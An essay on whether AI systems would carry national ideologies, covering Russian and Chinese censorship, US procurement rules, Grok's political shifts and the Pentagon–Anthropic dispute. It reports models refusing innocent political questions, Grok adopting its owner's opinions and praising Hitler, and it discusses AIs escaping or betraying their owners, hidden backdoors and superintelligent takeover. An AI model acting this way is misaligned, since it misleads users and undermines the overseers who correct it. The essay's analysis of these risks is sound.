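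The books on Malofeyev's reading list contain tens of millions of words at most, far too few to build a modern model, since developers pretrain large models on trillions. But they could take an existing model and train it further on those books. Waight and colleagues changed an American model's answers about China with only 6,400 articles, so the religious and nationalist writing on the list might noticeably change a model's views on marriage or authority. Training a model on Fedorov's collected writings in the same way would produce a chatbot that sounded like him, but that wouldn't show whether an AGI trained this way would pursue his task.

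### What Russian models refuse to discuss

Existing Russian models show more signs of political caution than of any philosophy. A Ghent University study of 14 leading models, reported by The Moscow Times in July 2025, found the highest levels of political censorship in YandexGPT and GigaChat, above the Chinese models. The two Russian models routinely replied to politically sensitive questions that they could not discuss the subject, or suggested that the user look elsewhere.

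Anna Ryzhova, a researcher at the University of Passau who studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda, has since reported similar behavior. She told Meduza that GigaChat and Yandex's newer assistant, Alice AI, refuse even innocent questions about Putin, such as whether he is a good leader. Meduza's summary of the interview gives no refusal rates, so we can't tell whether the models have become more or less restrictive since the Ghent study.

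The new law can't have caused the refusals in the Ghent study, which came out a year before Putin signed it. A more likely cause is the companies' dependence on the state. Kuteynikov and Popovets name Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS as the leading developers and point out that all four need state licences, contracts and goodwill. Sber is state-controlled, and government-approved investors have bought Yandex. Managers at these companies have good reason to block every question about the president, even those the model would answer flatteringly.

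This is even weaker evidence of an ideology than the Chinese refusals are, because a loyal model would presumably call Putin a good leader. The Russian models' mixed results in the tests by Buyl and colleagues don't suggest a firm doctrine either. The planned values check may change this, because if laboratories score what a model says about patriotism, developers will need it to answer. But the scheme Kuteynikov and Popovets describe has no limit on refusals like the one China has, so refusing to answer might remain the safest response.

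### Cosmist ideas outside Russia

A Cosmist AGI would not have to be Russian. The American researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. He took the name from the Russian Cosmists for his own philosophy, in which people develop thinking machines, merge with technology and spread through the universe. His book includes a version of Fedorov's task, in which science resurrects the dead by copying them into the future. Goertzel does not claim a special destiny for Russia, and AI is much more central to his book than it could have been to Fedorov's work.

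American technology companies pursue some of the same aims. Genovese applies the label "American cosmists" to billionaires such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel, who have invested in space travel or life extension. He believes this may be the first serious practical pursuit of Fedorov's dreams since the Soviet space programme, though he does not claim that Fedorov directly influenced them. Fedorov wanted all of humanity to work together to resurrect the dead, whereas Genovese portrays the billionaires as wanting to escape from society. Still, the United States is a better example than Russia of a country whose AI developers already want to settle space.

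Longtermism is a largely Western school of thought that gives great moral weight to people who will live in the distant future. Like Cosmism, it is interested in space and the very long run. The Latecomer compares Fedorov with the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist. Both think humanity should eventually spread beyond the Earth. Fedorov wanted to go as soon as possible, with a single task already chosen, while MacAskill would prefer to spend centuries working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. He would probably want to avoid an AGI devoted to the common task.

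Fedorov also differed from longtermists in caring mainly about people who had already died, rather than people not yet born. Any developer could train an AGI on either view, since the books are available in many languages.

The overlap weakens the link between Cosmism and Russian power in another way. According to Genovese, Vernadsky and the Cosmist biophysicist Alexander Chizhevsky developed their ideas as universal ones. The Soviet historian Lev Gumilyov then used them to argue that cosmic energy gives certain ethnic groups a drive to conquer, and he placed Russians and other peoples of the steppe among the most favoured. Gumilyov in turn inspired Dugin. An AGI trained on Dugin could well be nationalist, but its nationalism would come from these later writers. Outsiders could not tell from the word "Cosmism" alone whether to expect an AGI that valued everyone who ever lived or one that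 ranked peoples.

### Could Russia build an AGI first?

None of this would matter much to the world if Russia could not build an AGI, and it is currently well behind. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector. He blames Russia's lag on the war in Ukraine, sanctions and the emigration of specialists, as well as weak property rights and courts that do not protect businesses from the state. The most successful Russian technology entrepreneurs now work abroad. For example, Nebius, a Netherlands-based company set up by Yandex's founder, signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power.

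China is a counterexample to his claim that countries where a small circle has all the power are destined for technological stagnation, since it is well ahead of every country except the United States. His more specific points about Russia don't depend on that claim. Russia's research spending as a share of its economy has barely changed since 2010, and sanctions would rule out a deal like the one Nebius made.

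Russia also lacks the chips. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that export controls bar it from the most advanced Western processors and that its own designs are years away. Its developers use Chinese chips, along with Western ones bought before the controls or smuggled in through other countries. Their models do not appear on international rankings and place well outside the top ten on Russian-language ones.

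Russia could try to catch up by concentrating its chips and engineers in one project, or by stealing a rival's model weights. A future discovery might also make AGI much cheaper to build. But Russia would most likely still get AGI after someone else, and the claim that Cosmism could gain lasting power worldwide depends on Russia getting it first and staying ahead.

Meanwhile, Russian firms depend on Chinese models. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, and T-Bank and MTS built their models on successive versions of Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers modelled the design on DeepSeek's. The rule for sovereign models would seem to exclude models built on Qwen, since the developer must carry out every stage itself. The looser rule for national models may allow them if the Chinese components have an open licence.

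A Russian AGI made in this way would start with whatever the model had learned from its training in China. Its developers could then add Orthodox texts, Fedorov's common task or the official list of traditional values. They would test its answers on patriotism and the family, but might not think to check whether it still sided with China in a border dispute.

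## Whose values do American models carry?

The United States has no equivalent of the values checks that China runs and Russia is planning. A company can release a chatbot with almost any politics to the American public, and no regulator tests its political answers first. The federal government influences what models say mainly as a customer. Otherwise, a model's values depend on what the company decides to train for, and sometimes on the opinions of one owner.

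### What the government asks of the models it buys

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that neither Americans nor other countries want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions accurately and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

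The order's definition of neutrality names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order counts unconscious bias and systemic racism among DEI's concepts. Many social scientists study both, so a developer can't easily tell whether an accurate summary of that research would count as truth-seeking or as dogma. The order gives clearer examples of bias, such as an image generator that changed the race of Vikings and of America's Founding Fathers, as Google's Gemini did in 2024.

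The order binds federal agencies directly and companies only through their contracts with those agencies. It also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A company with no federal customers can ignore it, whereas a Chinese company that fails its security assessment can't launch. But the largest American developers want federal contracts, and maintaining a separate model for the government costs money, so the rules could still affect the version that everyone else uses.

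The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies, turned the order into instructions that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without its reference to DEI. Agencies had to include the two principles in new contracts immediately and in existing ones where practicable, and they had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

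At a minimum, vendors must provide their acceptable use rules, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and instructions for users. They must also give users a way to report biased answers. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises this approach for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for not scrutinising existing contracts closely enough.

An agency that wants more information can ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. These questions address country of origin more directly than the rest of the guidance. If a company offered an agency a service built on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, the agency could ask what Alibaba had done to satisfy Chinese regulators.

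### From neutrality to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, struggled to write neutrality into contracts. Its March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. The June draft dropped that qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A trade group that represents Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM replied that nobody can guarantee perfect accuracy because language models give probabilistic answers, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) by the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA (商傳媒).

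GSA largely gave way. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

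In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomes the change and says it reflects "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. A Democratic administration could use the same clause to test for opinions that the current administration likes, so if this counts as state doctrine, it may change every four years.

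The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on October 20. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the accompanying memo calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk.

By late 2026, the government had written a lot of contract language but had done very little visible enforcement. No agency is publicly known to have cancelled a contract because a model failed the neutrality test. In September 2025, GSA agreed to let agencies buy xAI's Grok for 42 cents per agency, although advocacy groups had asked the government to bar Grok for failing the order's standards. The Pentagon did designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but because of a dispute over military use, not a test under this order. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*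 (2026) reported that the designation was still in place in September.

### "American values" in the AI Action Plan

The White House published an AI Action Plan on the day Trump signed the order. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. The plan's text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is more openly national than the order. It calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and for exporting American hardware, models and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It also objects that international bodies have proposed codes of conduct promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values".

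The plan never defines American values. The closest it comes is a heading that pairs them with free speech. A developer who wanted to train a model on American values would have to decide, for example, whether those values include gun ownership, which Americans disagree about.

The plan also recommends removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risks. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The center did so that September and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

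The order calls for neutral models, while the plan calls for models that reflect American values. The two are consistent only if the American values in question are objectivity and free speech. That is a respectable position, but a government that restricts criticism of religion or the monarchy would hardly consider such a model neutral. Putin's complaint about Western ethics in AI rests on the same observation.

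*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of GSA's clause, defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". The definition doesn't include values, so Gemini and Grok both qualify regardless of how they answer political questions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they train for

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave and use it in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and released a greatly expanded version in January 2026. OpenAI revises its *Model Spec* (2025) every few months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update on August 18, 2026 that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and they describe no changes about politics.

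| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on contested issues, much like a professional who deals with the public | The model should have no agenda of its own and should describe significant views fairly |
| Limits of neutrality | No false balance where the evidence is clear | The model should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong |
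| Users in other countries | Claude should act in ways that people from many traditions could accept | The model should take account of what is sensitive in the user's culture, but still help users explore it |
| Whose instructions count | Anthropic's, then those of businesses that deploy Claude, then users' | OpenAI's, then developers', then users' |
| Duty to the United States | None | None |

The two documents are similar on politics. Both allow a business to ask for one-sided material in some circumstances, such as practice for a debate. OpenAI's Model Spec treats refusing to discuss controversial topics as one way of steering users, so the refusals that Chinese developers use to satisfy their regulator would count as faults under it.

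Neither company tells its model to favour Americans or advance American interests. Anthropic's constitution comes closest to a position on governments when it tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude is to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, open and subject to checks such as courts and elections. An American president who tried to stay in office illegally would fail that test, but so would most one-party states, which is one reason a Chinese official might call the document partisan. Anthropic says the constitution does not fully cover some models it trains for specialised uses.

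Models trained on OpenAI's or Anthropic's guidelines answer to the company before any nation, and both sets of guidelines take the company's own interests into account. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists maintaining "OpenAI's license to operate" as one of three goals, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. Anthropic wants Claude to consider legal and reputational damage that Claude's conduct could cause the company, but not to otherwise favour the company's interests when helping people.

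### How even-handed the models are

A company's published principles describe how it wants its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. In November 2025, Anthropic tested several models with pairs of requests that asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. It rated Grok 4 even-handed in 96% of pairs, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model did the main grading, which is a reason for caution, although it scored Grok 4 above Claude.

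A later Washington Post analysis looks much worse for both companies. According to 商傳媒's summary, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 47%, and it never gave only the right-leaning side.

The models had changed between the two tests, and the tests measure different things. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when someone asks it a direct question. The Post's count can't show whether each left-leaning answer was biased, because on some issues the evidence may favour one side. Even so, a model that never gives only the right-leaning side is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's aim for people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair.

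OpenAI has also compared its principles with public opinion. It asked people to rank possible answers and then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that the rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered in areas including political content, sexual content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk founded xAI and has often complained in public about the politics of its model, Grok. Grok answers questions on his social network, X, so millions of people can see what happens when he or his staff change it.

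The first widely noticed case involving one of Musk's own political causes came in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has repeatedly promoted the idea that white farmers there face genocide. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation, so changing it does not alter the weights. The company did not name who was responsible, but it began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised stricter reviews of changes to them.

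Musk next intervened openly. In June, he called one of Grok's answers to a user "objectively false" and wrote that he was working on it. The answer was that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. In early July, he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Under its published instructions, Grok was now to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

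On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and later apologised. It said the underlying model was not at fault and blamed old instructions that were accidentally reactivated for 16 hours. Some of these told Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people. Whatever the cause, nobody at xAI appears to have wanted this result. An owner can change a model's politics quickly without being able to control what the new politics will be.

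The New York Times later tested versions of Grok from that summer on 41 political questions. By July 11, answers to more than half had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The newspaper also reported that Grok had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next version named low fertility rates, one of Musk's best-known worries.

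The most revealing episode for a future AGI came soon after xAI released Grok 4 that July. When users asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. As far as anyone outside xAI could tell, the company had not instructed it to agree with Musk. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but that, because xAI had built it, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added an instruction telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

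If xAI's explanation is correct, a model can infer whose views to adopt from knowing who built it. A system built in a government laboratory might likewise look for the opinion of the country's president, even if its engineers had never trained it to be loyal. One instruction was apparently enough to discourage this behavior in Grok, but people could notice it only because Grok's searches were visible to users.

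### A shared liberal outlook, or rival companies?

One reading of this evidence is that American companies spread a liberal, individualist outlook that they mistake for neutrality. Suppose a young woman in a traditional family asks a chatbot whether she should marry the man her parents have chosen. An even-handed model might set out the arguments on both sides and tell her that the decision is hers, but her parents would dispute that it is. Anthropic's constitution includes autonomy and political and religious freedom among the values Claude should weigh, and a model can treat every American political party equally while taking these values for granted.

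The tests of even-handedness would also miss an assumption that Democrats and Republicans share. Anthropic acknowledged that its test focused on American politics, and The Washington Post sorted answers into an American left and right. The international survey by Zhang and colleagues did find a lean of this kind, towards secular values and self-expression.

But that lean is weak evidence of American influence in particular. Chinese models have also closely matched American culture, so a Chinese company could spread the same outlook.

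The opposite reading is that country of origin explains little, because American companies disagree with one another. Gemini and Grok, for example, favoured different kinds of public figures in the study by Buyl and colleagues. The changes to Grok in 2025 strengthen this case, because its politics moved within weeks while it remained an American model. Musk's posts would have been a better guide to its answer about Western civilisation than the AI Action Plan.

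This second reading is weak because it depends on which questions people ask. Two American models may be far apart on immigration or taxes but look much more alike on the subjects that Beijing censors. American models answered nearly all of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics, while Chinese models refused many of them. Country of origin seems to matter most where a government punishes companies for particular answers, and the American government has so far punished very few.

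An American AGI would therefore probably take individual choice for granted, as today's models do, including many Chinese ones. Its views on issues that divide Americans would depend more on which company built it and whether that company's owner could rewrite its instructions overnight.

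## Would a military or state-run project build in loyalty to one nation?

An AI loyal to one government serves that government whatever the AI's own values are. Whether a system is loyal in this sense depends on whose orders it follows and who can replace or retrain it if it refuses. Any government that paid for an AGI would want it to obey, and a military would probably insist on obedience.

In their 2018 chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger gave reasons to expect military projects to take the lead in AI, and described how that might affect the AI's values. AI companies have since built far more capable systems, so we can partly check the argument against what happened.

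### The case for a military AGI

Turchin and Denkenberger argued that an AI that works with its owners has an advantage over one that must escape them. To escape, an AI would have to be small, quick and attentive to the outside world, which would conflict with improving itself, because that would require it to grow larger and spend a long time on its own workings. Cooperative owners could also help if a failed upgrade stopped the AI from running. Turchin and Denkenberger expected the leading owners to be military, but they did not expect the partnership to last, since the AI might betray its owners after they had taken over the world together.

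So far, private companies have built most of the leading models. They work closely with their models and sell the results to the public, so a company can benefit if cooperation speeds up development, without planning any conquest. Turchin and Denkenberger partly allowed for this. They thought that a company like Google might offer the best conditions for such a project, and that governments might seize civilian research once its military value was obvious, as happened at the start of the American atomic bomb project. In their account, armed forces rarely fund basic science but move fast when they see a promising result. This part of the argument has proved more accurate than the prediction that the military would lead.

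They also argued that the people who start such a project will not be typical. Most people would hesitate to launch something that could destroy them, so whoever goes ahead is likely to enjoy risk and want power. Better methods of controlling AI could make this worse. Even a reckless person has reason to wait while nobody knows how to control a powerful AI, but once control looks possible, they have reason to go ahead. The AI might then be perfectly aligned with its creator and still have values that most people would find dangerous.

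Turchin and Denkenberger expected this selection to matter only if many groups could build the AI and most of them declined. Today, few companies can afford to build a leading model, and those that can are going ahead. In any case, a founder who wanted power would want an AI that obeyed the founder, which is frightening but isn't loyalty to a nation.

Nationality matters more directly when a military system needs a definition of the enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined that an AI ordered to kill a group called "enemies" might kill everyone if the category of non-enemies disappeared. Two such AIs on opposite sides could together threaten all of humanity. But a list of enemies is not an ideology. A government that changed its alliances could change the list without changing the rest of the system.

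Finally, a military AI might keep relying on force even after it had abandoned its original aim. If it had become very good at fighting, it might choose violence where negotiation would work, and it could always find another possible enemy to prepare for, even hypothetical aliens. Turchin and Denkenberger compared this to the Soviet Union, which promised to improve workers' lives and then spent enormous sums on weapons. If they are right, a nationalist AGI might eventually stop caring about its nation because preparing for war would have become its purpose.

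There is little evidence for this last step. In today's military deployments, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't pick up habits from the operations it assists. But its developer could train a later model on records of those operations, and a system that kept learning during use would be more likely to pick up such habits.

### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept

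The clearest public test of these ideas is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California laid out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own versions, called Claude Gov. Military users had looser rules than the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's published principles give Claude no special duty to the United States, but the surveillance ban in its military contract terms protected only Americans.

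For a long time, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. But that autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon answered that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

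On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

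Amodei replied publicly on February 26. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the government, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the government wanted. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He described its position as "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and promised a move to "a better and more patriotic service".

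Hegseth evidently meant "patriotic" to describe a supplier that would accept the Pentagon's terms. The negotiations were about which lawful orders a private company could rule out in advance, not about Claude's opinions of America, socialism or anything else.

### The fear of a hidden loyalty

The Pentagon's formal case against Anthropic was partly about whom Claude would serve in a crisis. In a memo dated March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He called the model a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

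Lin found nothing to support this. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. Its two bans were only contract terms, which it could not enforce by technical means. In this practical sense, the Pentagon already controlled its copies of Claude.

The government eventually gave up most of the argument about remote access, but still maintained that Anthropic could secretly train a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". That is harder to rule out, since every developer's choices influence what its models will and won't do. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each model before use, and that the government had not explained why those tests were inadequate. But tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, which might arise in a war. A government worried about this would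 have a reason to train its own AGI, or at least to supervise the training.

### How the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | A designation under a defence procurement law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | A designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
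| Early ruling | Granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Largely for Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Reason for the Pentagon's action | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Evidence of a security risk | None specific to Anthropic beyond a claimed loss of trust | "Ample support" |

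Lin pointed out that the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. She also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

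The appeals court gave much more weight to the government's judgement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority was troubled by restrictions trained or built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had attributed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to staff using the public version of Claude. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

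The two rulings can both stand because they cover different measures. The appeals court left in place the label that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those run by its contractors. Lin struck down the wider ban across the federal government and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received such a label in September, and the government's appeal against the March injunction was pending in October.

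On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

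### Who prevails when the state and the developer disagree?

The government also used export controls against Anthropic while these cases were under way. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In an October analysis, Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

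The American government has therefore shown that it can stop a company from offering a model, at least for 19 days, but not that it can make an unwilling company build the model it wants. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic kept its two bans but lost the Pentagon as a customer. A court ruling that upheld an order to supply Claude without restrictions would have been much stronger evidence that an American AGI would obey the state.

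A government may not need to compel any company if it can choose among suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon keeps buying from companies that accept its terms and excludes those that don't, the AI in its systems will become more obedient even if no official takes part in training it. This resembles the selection that Turchin and Denkenberger described, except that the government selects the suppliers.

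The same dispute might not play out this way in other countries. Anthropic could criticise the president, sue his government and win in one court. Russia's leading developers depend on the state for licences and contracts, and a Chinese developer that fails its security assessment can't launch. Developers in both countries would probably give way long before a disagreement became public. Even in the United States, a government that tolerated a refusal over today's models might not tolerate one over an AGI it believed would decide a war.

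### Do models take sides when they give military advice?

A model that obeyed a government's orders would be less useful to that government if its advice favoured another country. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, published in 2025 by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances. Five of the models were American, one was French and one was Chinese.

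A model's country of origin did not predict how aggressive its advice was. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but so did two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest of Meta's Llama models in the test. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain.

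The results show a bias that should worry a military planner, but they don't show whether the models favour China and Russia, the United States, or neither. A model that tells an American president to send warships and a Chinese president to negotiate might be favouring China. It might instead be predicting what each country would do, because it was trained on many accounts of American interventions. Or it could be giving the American president the strategy it rates as stronger.

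A loyal American AGI would help an American general and refuse, or quietly sabotage, a Russian one. A better test of loyalty would therefore give a model the same conflict from both sides and have experts judge whether it planned equally well for each. The benchmark models are also from 2024, and none had the specialised training a military project would provide, so Claude Gov would be a more relevant model to test.

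### Obeying the law instead of a leader

If allegiance to a leader is dangerous, developers could instead train AI to obey the law, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about AI "henchmen" that would carry out any order from the person in charge, including illegal ones. A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. Replacing officials with obedient AI agents would remove that check, so the paper calls for agents that refuse to break the law even when their own users tell them to.

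Suppose a president lost an election and ordered the military's AGI to arrest the winner. An AGI loyal to the president would obey, but one loyal to the law would refuse and would take orders from the new president after the inauguration. Loyalty to the law would make it much harder for one person to use a national AGI to stay in power.

An AGI built to follow the law could still carry its country's ideology, because law is national too. An AGI that followed Chinese law would have to uphold core socialist values, and one that complied with Russia's rules for sovereign models would have to conform to traditional Russian values. A government that controls its legislature can also make almost anything legal. If the law required the persecution of a minority, a law-following AGI might help, whereas an AGI with some moral principles of its own might refuse.

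The Pentagon dispute is a problem for the proposal even in a democracy. The government demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses," and Anthropic refused because it thought surveillance law was out of date. An AI that followed only the law would have satisfied the Pentagon.

Someone must also decide what the law is. Within a month, two courts ruled in opposite ways on much the same conduct. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could lawfully cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. An AGI in the middle of a military operation could not wait for an appeal, so it would need a rule for doubtful cases. If that rule were to accept the government's interpretation, it would bring back much of the loyalty that the proposal was supposed to prevent.

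International law would be less tied to one nation, and it already forbids some of the worst orders, such as deliberate attacks on civilians. But governments disagree about its details and often escape punishment for breaking it. A more modest design would have the AGI follow its country's law but always refuse a short list of acts, including genocide and helping anyone seize power illegally. American and Chinese generals might both accept the ban on genocide, but they would have more trouble agreeing on what counts as seizing power illegally.

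## Would a far more capable system keep the values it was given?

The strongest version of the claim is true only if national values persist while the system becomes far more capable than anything its makers have tested, and the most serious objection is that they may not. If alignment fails, AGI will pursue goals that no nation chose, and it will hardly matter where it was built, even if the government picked obedient suppliers, tested their models and wrote its doctrine into law.

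### If alignment fails

The objection starts from the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine would not automatically be wise or kind. It could devote itself to the glory of Russia or to counting grains of sand.

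The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It allows for a highly intelligent nationalist AGI, but it doesn't settle whether training would produce one. Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek many of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own survival. An AGI with a goal nobody chose could therefore be as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other.

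Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that with present methods, nobody can choose what a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) will want. Training only rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. People now understand this and still use contraception. Similarly, an AGI could know exactly what the Kremlin wants and have no desire to provide it.

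If they are right, a superintelligence built in America, China or Russia would lead to human extinction, because its goals would not depend on keeping people alive. The country might affect how soon and how carelessly someone built the superintelligence, but no country would benefit.

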